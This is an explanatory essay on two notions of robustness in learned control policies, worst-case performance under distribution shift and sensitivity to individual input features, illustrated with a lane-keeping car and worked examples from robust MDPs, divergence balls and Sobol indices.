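# Worst-case distribution shift and feature sensitivity as notions of robustness in learned policies

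## Learned policies and two questions about their robustness

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action. For example, an engineer might program a household thermostat to turn the heating on below 19 degrees. In a *learned* policy, a computer fits the rule to recorded data or finds it by trial and error. The result is usually a neural network, a formula with so many adjustable numbers that nobody can check it line by line. Before people let such a rule steer a car or move a robot arm, they want to know whether it is robust, meaning that it keeps working when conditions change. Robustness can refer to several properties, including how well the policy performs under the most damaging change it could meet and how much its output depends on any single part of its input. Both have exact definitions that use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning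 in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

### A car that keeps its lane

Lane keeping is a good running example because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts it among the early and relatively simple uses of reinforcement learning in driving. The car's *state* at each instant consists of its position across the lane, its heading and speed, the bend of the road, and the grip of the tyres. The policy receives an *observation*, here a camera image, rather than the state itself, and outputs an *action*, here a steering command. The car then moves, and the camera takes another image. The policy and the car form a *closed loop* because each action affects the next observation.

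Controllers like this already run in ordinary cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes comma.ai's controller, which learned from recordings of human driving. It takes images from two cameras and outputs a desired turning curvature and acceleration, although a conventional cruise controller still handles the speed on the road. Over about two months, 500 users made more than 40,000 trips with each of two versions.

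A policy that learns by trial and error needs a *reward*, a number it receives at every step. *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) includes the term 1 − |Δx|/d, where Δx is the car's distance from the centreline and d is a fixed scale. This term is 1 at the centreline and falls steadily towards the edge. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses minus the square of the distance, which makes the penalty for a one-metre drift a hundred times that for a ten-centimetre drift, rather than ten times as in *BLIP-FusePPO*. The choice of reward matters because "harm" to a policy normally means lost reward.

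The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a perfectly centred car earns 1 per step and γ is 0.9, a drive that never ends has a return of 10. In the simulator used in *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025), the car goes back to the start once it strays more than 1.5 metres from its path. If that ended the episode after ten steps, the return would be about 6.5. Wind, traffic and sometimes the policy itself involve chance, so researchers usually judge a policy by its *expected* return, the average over possible episodes.

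The *action-value*, or Q-value, Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the car is 30 centimetres left of centre on a straight road and can turn slightly right, go straight on or turn slightly left. Made-up but plausible Q-values for these actions are 9.6, 9.1 and 6.5. If the policy misreads the road for one step and goes straight on instead of right, the expected return falls by 0.5. If it turns left instead, the expected return falls by 3.1. Both misreadings change the policy's output, but the second does about six times as much harm. Many game-playing systems train a network to estimate Q for every available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

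The formal framework is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, a reward function and usually the discount γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When the policy receives observations instead of states, the process is *partially observable*, and the definition adds a table, O(x|s), for the probability of observation x in state s. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use this version as their general model because the policy cannot observe the full state in most real applications. For instance, a single photograph of a road does not show how fast the car is drifting sideways. The comma.ai policy works from the last two seconds of images.

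### Where a shift can enter

*Distribution shift* occurs when a model is used on data from a different probability distribution than the data it learned from. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as p_train ≠ p_test and divides it into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes.

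These types fit a classifier, which takes an input, returns a label and is finished. A policy acts, and its actions have consequences, so a change has more ways in. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step of interaction into five factors:

p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

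Any of these factors can shift. The starting state can change, as when every training run began mid-lane but the real car starts in a lay-by. The observation mechanism can change if somebody knocks the camera, so that the same road position produces a different image. The way the policy runs can change if engineers round its numbers to fit a cheaper chip, so that the same observation yields a different action. The dynamics can change on ice, where the same steering command has a different effect. The reward can change if the operator now wants the car to keep left of centre.

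Classifications of robustness differ on where to place disturbances to executed actions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty simulated tasks, has a separate category for disturbances that come between the command a policy outputs and the command the motors carry out. Wibowo and colleagues count the same disturbances as changes in dynamics, because they define the action as the command before any noise affects it. Both choices are reasonable, but "robust to changed dynamics" covers more in Wibowo and colleagues' scheme. Classifications also differ on whether to include rewards. Schott and colleagues exclude them from robustness in use because the reward function serves only during training.

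The effect of noise depends on whether it is added to a policy's observations or its actions. Gu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then added random noise at test time. Wibowo and colleagues calculated the resulting losses. Without noise, the return was 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced it to 901 when added to the observations, a loss of 84%, and to 3,790 when added to the actions, a loss of 34%. At 0.15, the losses were 89% and 47%. Noise of 0.10 on a joint sensor may not be as severe a disturbance as 0.10 on a motor command, or may be more severe, so these results don't establish that observations are the weaker point in general.

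A shift can also be undetectable from what the policy observes. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Then two things change together: only 30% of starts are now on the left, and the camera swaps left and right. The image "left" still appears 70% of the time, but every image is now wrong. Anyone monitoring only the images would notice nothing until the agent moved.

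The situations a policy meets can also change without an outside cause, as when small steering errors add up and carry a car into positions that no human driver recorded. Goff and colleagues compared a policy that had only imitated recordings with two that had practised in a simulator. The imitation-only policy predicted the recorded trajectories slightly better than either of the others, but it settled into a good lane position in only 5 of 24 test scenarios, while the other two did so in all 24. Much of the literature would call this drift into unrecorded positions a distribution shift, but Wibowo and colleagues would not, because no part of the mechanism changed.

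### Small changes and the worst of them

A change like nightfall is hard to measure, but a change to a list of numbers is usually measured with a *norm*. Suppose the lane-keeping policy should receive scaled values of (0.20, −0.10, 0.50) for offset, heading and road bend, but a faulty sensor reports (0.23, −0.14, 0.50). The difference is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.04. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, 0.05. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07. An *ε-ball* around an input contains every input within distance ε of it. With ε = 0.05, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube with sides of 0.10, the ℓ2 ball is a sphere and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron. The faulty reading is inside the cube, on the surface of the sphere and outside the octahedron, so whether it is permitted depends on the choice of norm.

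Using a single ε for all features is convenient but often misleading. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show this in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose policy receives eleven numbers as input. They added a constant error to one number at a time and averaged the total reward over 20 episodes. Without any error, the policy scored 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the score to 415, while the same error in the torso's angle did not reduce it (3,584). The ranking also changed with the size of the error. At 0.2 and 0.3, an error in the robot's height did the most damage.

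An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change, bounded in some norm, that an attacker chooses to do the policy the most harm. Take a steering rule that computes 2 × offset − 1 × heading + 0.1 × bend. If no input may move by more than 0.05, the strongest attack moves each one by the full 0.05 in whichever direction raises the output, which rises by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.155. The changes all add up instead of partly cancelling, as random errors would. For a neural network, which is not a weighted sum, the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input) supplies local weights for the same method. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used it on policies for four Atari video games, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 (an ℓ∞ limit) cut the score by half or more. This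 shows how sharply a network can react, although the attack could not be delivered through a normal screen image because rounding to 8-bit values erases a change that small. Huang and colleagues also raised the possibility that paint on a road might confuse a lane-following policy.

*Adversarial training* builds such attacks into the learning process. Schott and colleagues write it as a min-max problem: the attacker chooses the perturbation that maximizes the policy's expected cost, and training chooses the policy that minimizes this maximum. *Standard training*, which some papers call "vanilla", has no attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable and leave nothing to learn from, while weak ones teach no robustness. Adversarial training can still bring large gains. In *Robustness as a Transferable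 Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot-arm policy with adversarial patches in the images from both of its cameras, and success on one set of ten simulated tasks fell from 97.2% to 22.2%. Adversarial training brought it back to 96.2%, but those patches targeted the old policy. Recomputing them against the retrained policy gives a more trustworthy figure, which was 85.4% on these tasks. On a set of longer tasks, recomputing the patches lowered success from 85.2% to 43.8%.

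### Two questions

One question is how badly the policy can do under the worst permitted change. The answer is its lowest expected return over a set of changes specified beforehand, and it is undefined without that set.

How much does the policy's output depend on each feature? A *feature* here is a part or property of the input: a pixel, a sensor channel, the lighting of a scene. The answer is a whole list of numbers, one per feature, and each number measures how far the output moves when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Nothing in the list says whether the movement did any harm. (The Hopper experiment borrows from both questions, since it disturbed one feature at a time but recorded the reward.)

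Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, examined both worst-case distribution shift and feature sensitivity in adversarially trained and standard policies for Atari games, and presented the results as a start on relating adversarial training to "different notions of robustness". In that study, "worst-case distributional shift" means a perturbation of the game image with an ℓ∞ norm below 1/255, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit picture. This is much narrower than the statistical definition, p_train ≠ p_test, because it changes only the observations, and only slightly. A lane-keeping policy could withstand every such perturbation and still leave the road at dusk, when most of the pixels change by far more than 1/255. Schott and colleagues use "distribution shift" for changes in the dynamics of the environment, so two papers can both report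 robustness to distribution shift without having a single test in common.

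## Robustness as performance under the worst-case shift

The *robust value* of a policy is its lowest expected return over an *uncertainty set*, the collection of shifts that somebody has decided the policy should withstand. In symbols:

V(π, U) = min over Q in U of E_Q[return of π]

Here π is the policy, U is the uncertainty set, and each Q in U is one version of the conditions the policy might face. The Q that gives the minimum is the *worst-case shift*. Papers that measure costs or errors instead of rewards take a maximum, but the idea is the same.

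A minimum depends heavily on what it ranges over. Take two lane-keeping policies with these made-up expected returns:

| | Dry road | Wet road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9.5 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Policy B | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

If the set contains only dry and wet roads, A has a robust value of 8.0 and B has 7.5. If it also contains icy roads, A's value drops to 3.0 and B's to 6.0. B is then the more robust policy, although neither policy has changed.

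Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, point out that this definition guarantees that a policy's expected return in use is at least its robust value, provided the real conditions belong to the set. Enlarging the set makes it more likely to contain the real conditions, but can never raise the robust value and may lower it. The robust value equals the ordinary expected return when the set contains only the training conditions, and falls to the return of a car that crashes immediately when the set contains every imaginable condition. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) searches for the policy or model with the best worst case over a set of probability distributions, so it involves the same trade-off in choosing the size of the set.

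### Moving cases and reweighting them

For a policy with sensors, the simplest set is a norm ball around each observation:

V = min over ν of E[return of π], subject to ‖ν(x) − x‖ ≤ ε for every observation x

The rule ν swaps each true observation x for a nearby one before the policy receives it. Theorists call the resulting decision problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Korkmaz perturbs game images in this way. The limit applies to each observation separately, so an attacker cannot exceed it at a junction by making smaller changes on a straight stretch of road.

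A *Wasserstein ball* does permit that kind of saving. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other:

W(P, Q) = min over transport plans of E[c(x, x′)]

A transport plan moves the probability at each point x under P to destinations x′ under Q, at a cost of c(x, x′) per unit. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Suppose the cost is distance in centimetres and the Wasserstein ball has radius 1. The adversary (the usual name for whoever picks the worst case) may shift every recorded lane position by 1 cm, or one position in a hundred by a metre. The second is probably more dangerous, and no norm ball of 1 cm includes it. When the radius is small and the loss is smooth, training against a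 Wasserstein ball is close to penalizing the slope of the loss with respect to the input.

The choice of cost function c determines which shifts count as small. Zhu and colleagues suggest distances based on joint movement for a robot arm and distances along the route for navigation. For camera images there is no obvious choice, since it is unclear how far a rainy scene should be from a snowy one.

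With an *f-divergence*, nothing moves. The adversary only makes recorded cases more or less common. If L(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the weight on case x, the divergence is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L(x))]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(L) = L log L gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(L) = (L − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. A weight of 2 makes a case twice as common, but no finite weight can produce a case that had probability zero. If the recordings contain sun and rain, an f-divergence ball can include a month of almost constant rain and can never include snow. This is a serious restriction for a controller, since the conditions that worry people are often ones that nobody recorded. A Wasserstein ball can include snow, provided that the cost function puts snow within reach.

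### A failure that costs 10

Suppose that one trip in ten fails, that a failure costs 10, and that other trips cost nothing. The mean cost is 1. The variance is 0.1 × (10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 1)² = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. If the adversary changes the failure probability to q, the chi-squared divergence is

(q − 0.1)²/0.1 + (q − 0.1)²/0.9 = (q − 0.1)²/0.09

With a radius of 0.04, (q − 0.1)² can be at most 0.0036, so the failure probability q can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.16. At that limit, the mean cost rises from 1 to 1.6.

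There is a shortcut: the worst-case mean equals the ordinary mean plus the square root of the radius times the standard deviation, here 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. This works because the change in mean cost is the covariance between the weights and the costs, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The weights have a standard deviation of at most √0.04 = 0.2. The adversary reaches the limit by making the weights rise in a straight line with cost, which here means 1.6 for failed trips and about 0.93 for the rest. The shortcut breaks down when the straight line would require negative weights. In this example that happens at radii above 9, by which point every trip already fails. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in the chi-squared formula. With that convention, a radius of 0.04 gives a worst-case mean of about 1.85, so a radius means little without its formula.)

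Within that range, a policy is robust over a chi-squared ball if its loss has a low mean and a low spread. A policy whose loss is exactly 1 on every trip has a worst-case mean loss of 1 at any radius, because reweighting identical losses doesn't change their mean. It might still slide off the road the first time it drives on ice, because reweighting doesn't add conditions that were missing from the original trips.

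Another way to limit reweighting is to cap the weights by requiring Q(x)/P(x) ≤ 1/α, with α between 0 and 1. The worst case is then the mean over the worst subpopulation with share α of the cases, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst half of the trips, the failure probability doubles to 0.2 and the mean cost is 2. For the worst tenth, every trip fails and the mean cost is 10. A share of 0.625 gives a mean cost of 1.6, the same as the chi-squared result. The share α is easier to interpret than the radius of a ball, because a worst case of 1.6 at α = 0.625 means that any group making up at least 62.5% of trips has a mean cost of at most 1.6.

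In these figures, the adversary can pick trips by how they turned out, so bad luck is counted as a shift. If failures are pure chance, equally likely on every road and in all weathers, then no group defined by road and weather alone has an expected cost above 1. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, avoid this by averaging the loss over all cases that share the same values of the chosen variables before looking for the worst group.

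### When the dynamics can shift

So far the adversary has changed what the policy observes or which cases turn up. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the adversary picks the transition probabilities instead. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973, but it became an active field only in the mid-2000s, when Garud Iyengar and the pair Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published their papers on it. The problem is to find

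max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where R is the expected return and 𝒫 is a set of transition tables. One way to build 𝒫 is to start from an estimated table P̂ and allow each entry to be wrong by up to ε, with a smaller ε for transitions that turned up often in the data. Such a set describes ignorance about one fixed world rather than a change still to come. It also has a statistical reading: if the set contains the true table with 95% probability, the policy that solves the problem achieves at least its worst-case return with at least 95% probability.

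Finding the worst case can be very hard, even for a single fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this with an example where only one state gives a reward and the adversary tries to keep the system away from it as long as possible. The longest delay requires a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is NP-hard.

The usual way out is an assumption called *rectangularity*: the adversary chooses the transitions out of each state (or each pair of state and action) independently of the others. For the version with pairs, Iyengar proved that the robust value then satisfies a one-step equation:

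V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ × min over P in U(s, π(s)) of E[V(s′)]

Suppose a centred car earns 1 now, γ is 0.9, and the next state is worth 10 if the car stays centred and 6 if it drifts. If the probability of drifting is between 0.1 and 0.2, the minimum is at 0.2, which gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) = 9.28. A probability of 0.1 would give 9.64. A computer repeats this update for all states until the values converge.

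Assuming a rectangular uncertainty set can overstate the worst-case loss. For example, a steady crosswind from the left might lower a car's score by 3 points on left-hand bends and have no effect on right-hand ones, while a wind from the right does the opposite. On a road with one bend of each kind, the car loses 3 points whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set also includes a wind that changes direction between the bends, so the calculated loss is 6. Some of the pessimism in worst-case results therefore comes from assuming rectangularity to make them computable.

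Worst-case return also depends on whether the adversary must fix the environment once or can keep changing it. In an example by Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, after which the system returns to the start. There is no way to tell in advance which action is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose between them with equal probability each time, and with γ = 0.9 its worst-case return is 2.37. A policy that uses the result of its first action to choose later ones gets 4.29. If the adversary could secretly swap the two actions between visits, memory would not help.

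### Are worst-case sets too pessimistic?

Critics of broad uncertainty sets say that the worst case in them is often something that could never happen. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, note that a ball around the training distribution may include absurd shifts, such as negative ages. A Wasserstein ball can include negative ages, but a KL ball around recorded data cannot, because it only reweights the recorded ages. The paper studies *contextual bandits*, single-step decision problems in which a policy observes some facts, picks an action and receives a reward. On artificial data with returns between 0 and 1, the standard KL method's estimate of the worst-case return averaged −86, and a variant with separate balls for the inputs and the rewards averaged −35. Reweighting returns between 0 and 1 cannot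 produce a negative mean, so problems with the calculation probably contributed too. Raising these estimates to 0 would make them possible but uninformative, since the returns are already known to be at least 0.

The size of the shifts contributed a lot to this result. The KL methods set their radius by measuring how much parts of the training data differ from one another, and the largest difference in the artificial data was 2.25. In data from an experiment on encouraging people in Michigan to vote, the largest difference was only 0.13, and the two methods gave more sensible worst-case returns of 0.10 and 0.17.

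Singh and colleagues make a related complaint, that most broad sets let everything change at once, while real shifts usually change only some things. They tested each feature's distribution given all the others, and found changes in only 4 of 28 features between loans made before and after 2006. For a few pairs of US states in a census dataset, however, every feature had shifted.

The obvious reply is to keep the worst case and restrict what may vary. Subbaswamy and colleagues ask the user to sort the variables into three groups. The distribution of Z stays fixed, the distribution of W given Z may change, and V contains everything else, which responds to W and Z as before:

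P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

Only the middle factor shifts. In lane keeping, Z could be the road and the time of day, W the weather, and V the camera image and the car's position. The worst-case loss for a group that makes up a share α of the cases is then

max over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / α, subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = α

where μ is the average loss for given values of W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those cases that goes into the group. The constraint takes the same share from every value of Z. Without it, the adversary could simply fill the group with mountain roads at midnight.

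They tried this on a classifier that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. They asked how the classifier's accuracy would change if doctors ordered a certain lab test more or less often, with patient demographics and disease rates held fixed. The hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital ordered it for 23%. Among groups in the first hospital's data with a 23% testing rate, the one on which the classifier was least accurate contained 39% of the patients. The classifier's accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to its estimated accuracy on that group, and lower than at the first hospital.

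That prediction came true, though under favorable conditions. The two hospitals belonged to the same network and had similar patients, and the researchers knew which variable differed. Accuracy is also a weak test here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and the method holds that rate fixed. A classifier that never diagnosed sepsis would be useless, but it would count as perfectly robust because it would be 97.9% accurate under every shift in the set.

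Singh and colleagues applied the approach to policies. One of their policies picks doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and earns 1 for a correct dose and 0 otherwise. It did worse on patients whose race was not on record, so they tested it on samples with a growing proportion of such patients. When the worst-case estimate allowed only the distribution of race to shift, it was close to the policy's real value. When it allowed everything to shift, its mean squared error was around 0.7, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1 and worse than the error of around 0.1 from ignoring the shift altogether.

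They also evaluated policies over many steps. For a treatment policy in a sepsis simulator, the estimated value was −0.037 with no shift, −0.939 when all parts of the state could shift and −0.662 when only some could. In a grid world where the agent walks along a cliff, the corresponding figures at the milder of two settings were −1,136, −1,222 and −1,191. The worst case over a smaller set of shifts contained in a larger one cannot be lower, so the less pessimistic estimates don't show that the smaller set is the right one. The warfarin test is more convincing because it compared the estimates with what actually happened.

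Avery and colleagues restrict the set differently, using *structural equations* that express each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. They fit the equations to several parts of the training data and let each weight vary only within the range of values they found. On the artificial data, this method came much closer to the true worst case than either KL method, even when they deliberately gave it a wrong causal diagram. But the test favored the method, because the artificial data came from linear equations of this kind and the shifts in the test data were no larger than those in the training data. Avery and colleagues name a wrong model as the main limitation. The model would be wrong, for example, for a road that had changed more than any earlier road.

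There is an argument for using broad sets when nobody knows what will change or by how much. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues with artificial data, ignoring the shift gave the best estimates when the shift was tiny, the confined set did best when it was moderate, and the broad set did best when it was large. Worst-case shifts can be criticized as implausible, and confining the set therefore answers that criticism only to the extent that someone knows which variables will shift. Confining the set to the wrong variables gives a reasonable-looking estimate with nothing to show that it is wrong, whereas a set that is too broad gives an estimate so low that people notice.

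### The smallest shift that breaks a policy

All these methods need a size for the set, and it is hard to say why a radius should be 0.04 rather than 0.4. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question around. The user names the highest acceptable mean cost, y, and the method finds the smallest shift that reaches it:

I_y(P) = min of KL(Q‖P) over all Q with E_Q[cost] ≥ y

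They argue that engineers can usually say how much loss they could tolerate, but few could say how large a KL divergence to expect. Their approach follows the old debate about smoking and lung cancer, where the link became credible partly because a hidden factor, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain it away.

In the example with failures that cost 10, suppose the mean cost must stay below 1.6. The smallest breaking shift raises the failure probability to 0.16, and its size is 0.16 × log(0.16/0.1) + 0.84 × log(0.84/0.9) ≈ 0.017. A second policy has the same mean cost of 1 before any shift, but it costs 2 on half of its trips and nothing on the others. To reach a mean of 1.6, it would have to cost 2 on 80% of trips, which is a shift of about 0.19, or eleven times as large. In general, the smallest breaking shift multiplies the probability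 of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λ × cost), so the cases with the highest cost gain the most weight. The value of λ is just large enough to bring the mean up to y.

This measure works well for comparing policies, but to judge a single policy, someone still has to decide whether 0.017 is a lot. Like all measures based on f-divergences, it also misses shifts to conditions outside the data, because these have infinite KL divergence and so never count as the smallest. It is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 test trips contain no failures, which makes the estimated breaking shift infinite. Namkoong and colleagues prove that high thresholds make the estimate converge more slowly as data accumulate, and that no method can avoid this.

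In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a policy's sensors can change before the policy loses too much value. They start from a table of the probability of each observation in each state, and look for the largest δ for which changing the entries by at most δ each never lowers the policy's value by more than a chosen amount. The worst-case value never rises as δ grows, so a computer can find the largest δ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

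The tolerances varied widely. In a standard test problem called Tiger, an agent listens at two doors and has to avoid the one with a tiger behind it. If the policy may lose at most 25% of its value, the probabilities can be off by only 0.0149. In RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to examine, the tolerance was 0.7063. Even the worst possible sensor errors reduced the RockSample policy's value by no more than 35%, so they would be a poor explanation for a loss of half its value.

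Kraske and colleagues also compared an adversary who must choose one faulty table and keep it with one who can vary the fault based on what has happened so far. Their example is a rover that checks the grain size and texture of sand before it takes a short cut. It can cross large smooth grains or small angular ones, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. If the sand is large and angular, a fault that makes angular sand look smooth sends the rover into it after a correct size reading, but keeps it out after a wrong one. The adversary who can vary the fault does harm in both cases. The difference in this example was small. For a 10% loss of value, the tolerance was 0.1078 with a fixed fault and 0.1006 with a varying one. The worst case for the varying version can be computed in polynomial time, while the bound for the fixed version is exponential. The varying version is therefore a reasonable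 substitute when a slightly cautious answer will do.

Their comparison of two factory inspection policies shows why an engineer might want such a figure. One policy relies on a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other is designed for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both ordinarily let through roughly one faulty part in a hundred, but the policy designed for the worse machine tolerated far more measurement error before its results became unacceptable. The tolerance is a single number for the whole sensor model, however, so it doesn't show which reading an engineer should improve first.

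## Robustness as low sensitivity to individual features

An engineer deciding which sensor to improve needs to know the policy's sensitivity to each feature separately. Measuring each sensitivity requires choosing how far to move the feature, where to start it, and what to count as the output. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

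### Four measures

Let u be the policy's output, such as a steering command, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the features of its observation. The *gradient* lists the slopes ∂u/∂yᵢ. For the steering rule 2 × offset − 1 × heading + 0.1 × bend, it is (2, −1, 0.1) everywhere, but for a neural network it varies from one input to the next. The *Lipschitz constant* is a global bound on these slopes, the smallest L for which

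|u(y) − u(y′)| ≤ L × ‖y − y′‖ for every pair of inputs y and y′

With the ℓ∞ norm, the steering rule has a Lipschitz constant of L = 3.1, so moving every input by 0.05 could shift its output by 0.155. Sensitivity can also be measured separately for each feature by taking the steepest slope in that feature, which gives 2, 1 and 0.1.

A gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in a feature. If the wheel is already at full lock, the gradient with respect to lane offset is 0, although a large change in offset would turn the wheel back. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar problem in image classifiers, whose gradients often vanish when the score is near its maximum. A policy that picks from a list of actions has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere and jumps where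 it switches actions, so researchers usually differentiate the scores it uses to choose.

*Ablation* sets a feature to a baseline value bᵢ and records the change:

Aᵢ = |u(y) − u(y with yᵢ replaced by bᵢ)|

Ablating a feature in an image often means covering a patch with black or grey. Ablating one feature at a time can miss the importance of features that can substitute for each other. In an example from Fel and colleagues, covering an eye or the mouth in an image of a face may barely change a classifier's output, while covering both changes it a lot.

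*Sobol indices* divide up the variance of the output as the inputs vary over some distribution. Each feature has a first-order index S and a total index T:

Sᵢ = Var(E[u | yᵢ]) / Var(u)

Tᵢ = E[Var(u | every feature except yᵢ)] / Var(u)

A feature's first-order Sobol index, Sᵢ, is the share of the variance in the policy's output that the feature explains by itself. Its total index, Tᵢ, adds every interaction that involves the feature, so 0 ≤ Sᵢ ≤ Tᵢ ≤ 1 if the inputs are independent. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), analysts typically rank inputs by their first-order indices and dismiss an input only if its total index is close to zero. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) applies Sobol indices to a learned policy that adjusts how strongly a coarse simulation damps turbulence.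 The policy's input is the amount of swirling motion at each length scale. The largest scales contributed most to its output, followed by the smallest resolved scales.

An *intervention* changes a meaningful factor z, such as the lighting or the camera angle, and lets the camera or simulator produce the new observation:

I(z → z′) = E[|u(g(z′, w)) − u(g(z, w))|]

Here w is everything else about the scene, and g is the process that turns a scene into an observation. Changing noon to dusk alters thousands of pixels together, as real dusk would, but usually requires a simulator or a physical experiment. Editing the whole image is an easier compromise. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) computes Sobol indices for several such edits made at once.

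### A policy that multiplies two signs

Suppose a camera's image is sometimes mirrored. Let y₁ be +1 or −1 depending on the side of the image where the lane centre appears, and let y₂ be +1 for a normal image and −1 for a mirrored one. The policy u = y₁ × y₂ always steers in the correct direction. Assume y₁ and y₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

For u = y₁y₂, the slope with respect to y₁ is y₂ and the slope with respect to y₂ is y₁, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). Neither slope exceeds 1 in magnitude while the inputs stay between −1 and 1, but u has no finite Lipschitz constant over all real inputs. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero changes u from 1 to 0, so each ablation score is 1.

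The first-order Sobol index of y₁ is 0 because the expected output given y₁ is y₁ × E[y₂], which is 0 for every value of y₁ and so has no variance. The total index of y₁ is 1 because, with y₂ fixed, the output still flips between +1 and −1 as y₁ varies, which gives a variance of 1, equal to the whole variance of u. By symmetry, y₂ has the same indices. Anyone who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters, even though flipping either one reverses the steering.

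Intervening on the car's position or on the camera gives two more measures of sensitivity. Moving the car to the other side of the lane flips only y₁ and changes u by 2. Mirroring the camera flips both y₁ and y₂ and leaves u unchanged. The policy is therefore insensitive to mirroring, although it is very sensitive to y₂, the input that indicates whether the camera is mirrored.

Sobol indices also depend on how often each input value occurs. If only one camera in ten is mirrored, E[y₂] is 0.8. The first-order index of y₁ then rises from 0 to 0.8² = 0.64, and the total index of y₂ falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the policy hasn't changed. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, study how far the indices move when the assumed distribution is wrong. This dependence on the input distribution is a weakness for a policy that may face a distribution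 shift, because indices computed on the training data may not hold after the shift.

### Action, value estimate and return

A change in a feature can affect the action, the policy's estimate of its future return, or the return it actually obtains. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes these effects using the example of a car that follows road signs. The car loses 1 for each move and gains 10 on arrival. At the first junction, the arrow points right, but both routes are equally long. If the arrow is hidden and the car chooses at random, it turns left half the time, but its expected return is still 8. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, so hiding the arrow cuts the expected return from 9 to 4.

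Their example for value estimates is noughts and crosses. Every game between two perfect players is a draw, so an accurate estimate is 0 in every position they reach and doesn't depend on any square. The squares still affect the return, because when the opponent has two in a row, an agent that cannot see those marks may fail to block and lose.

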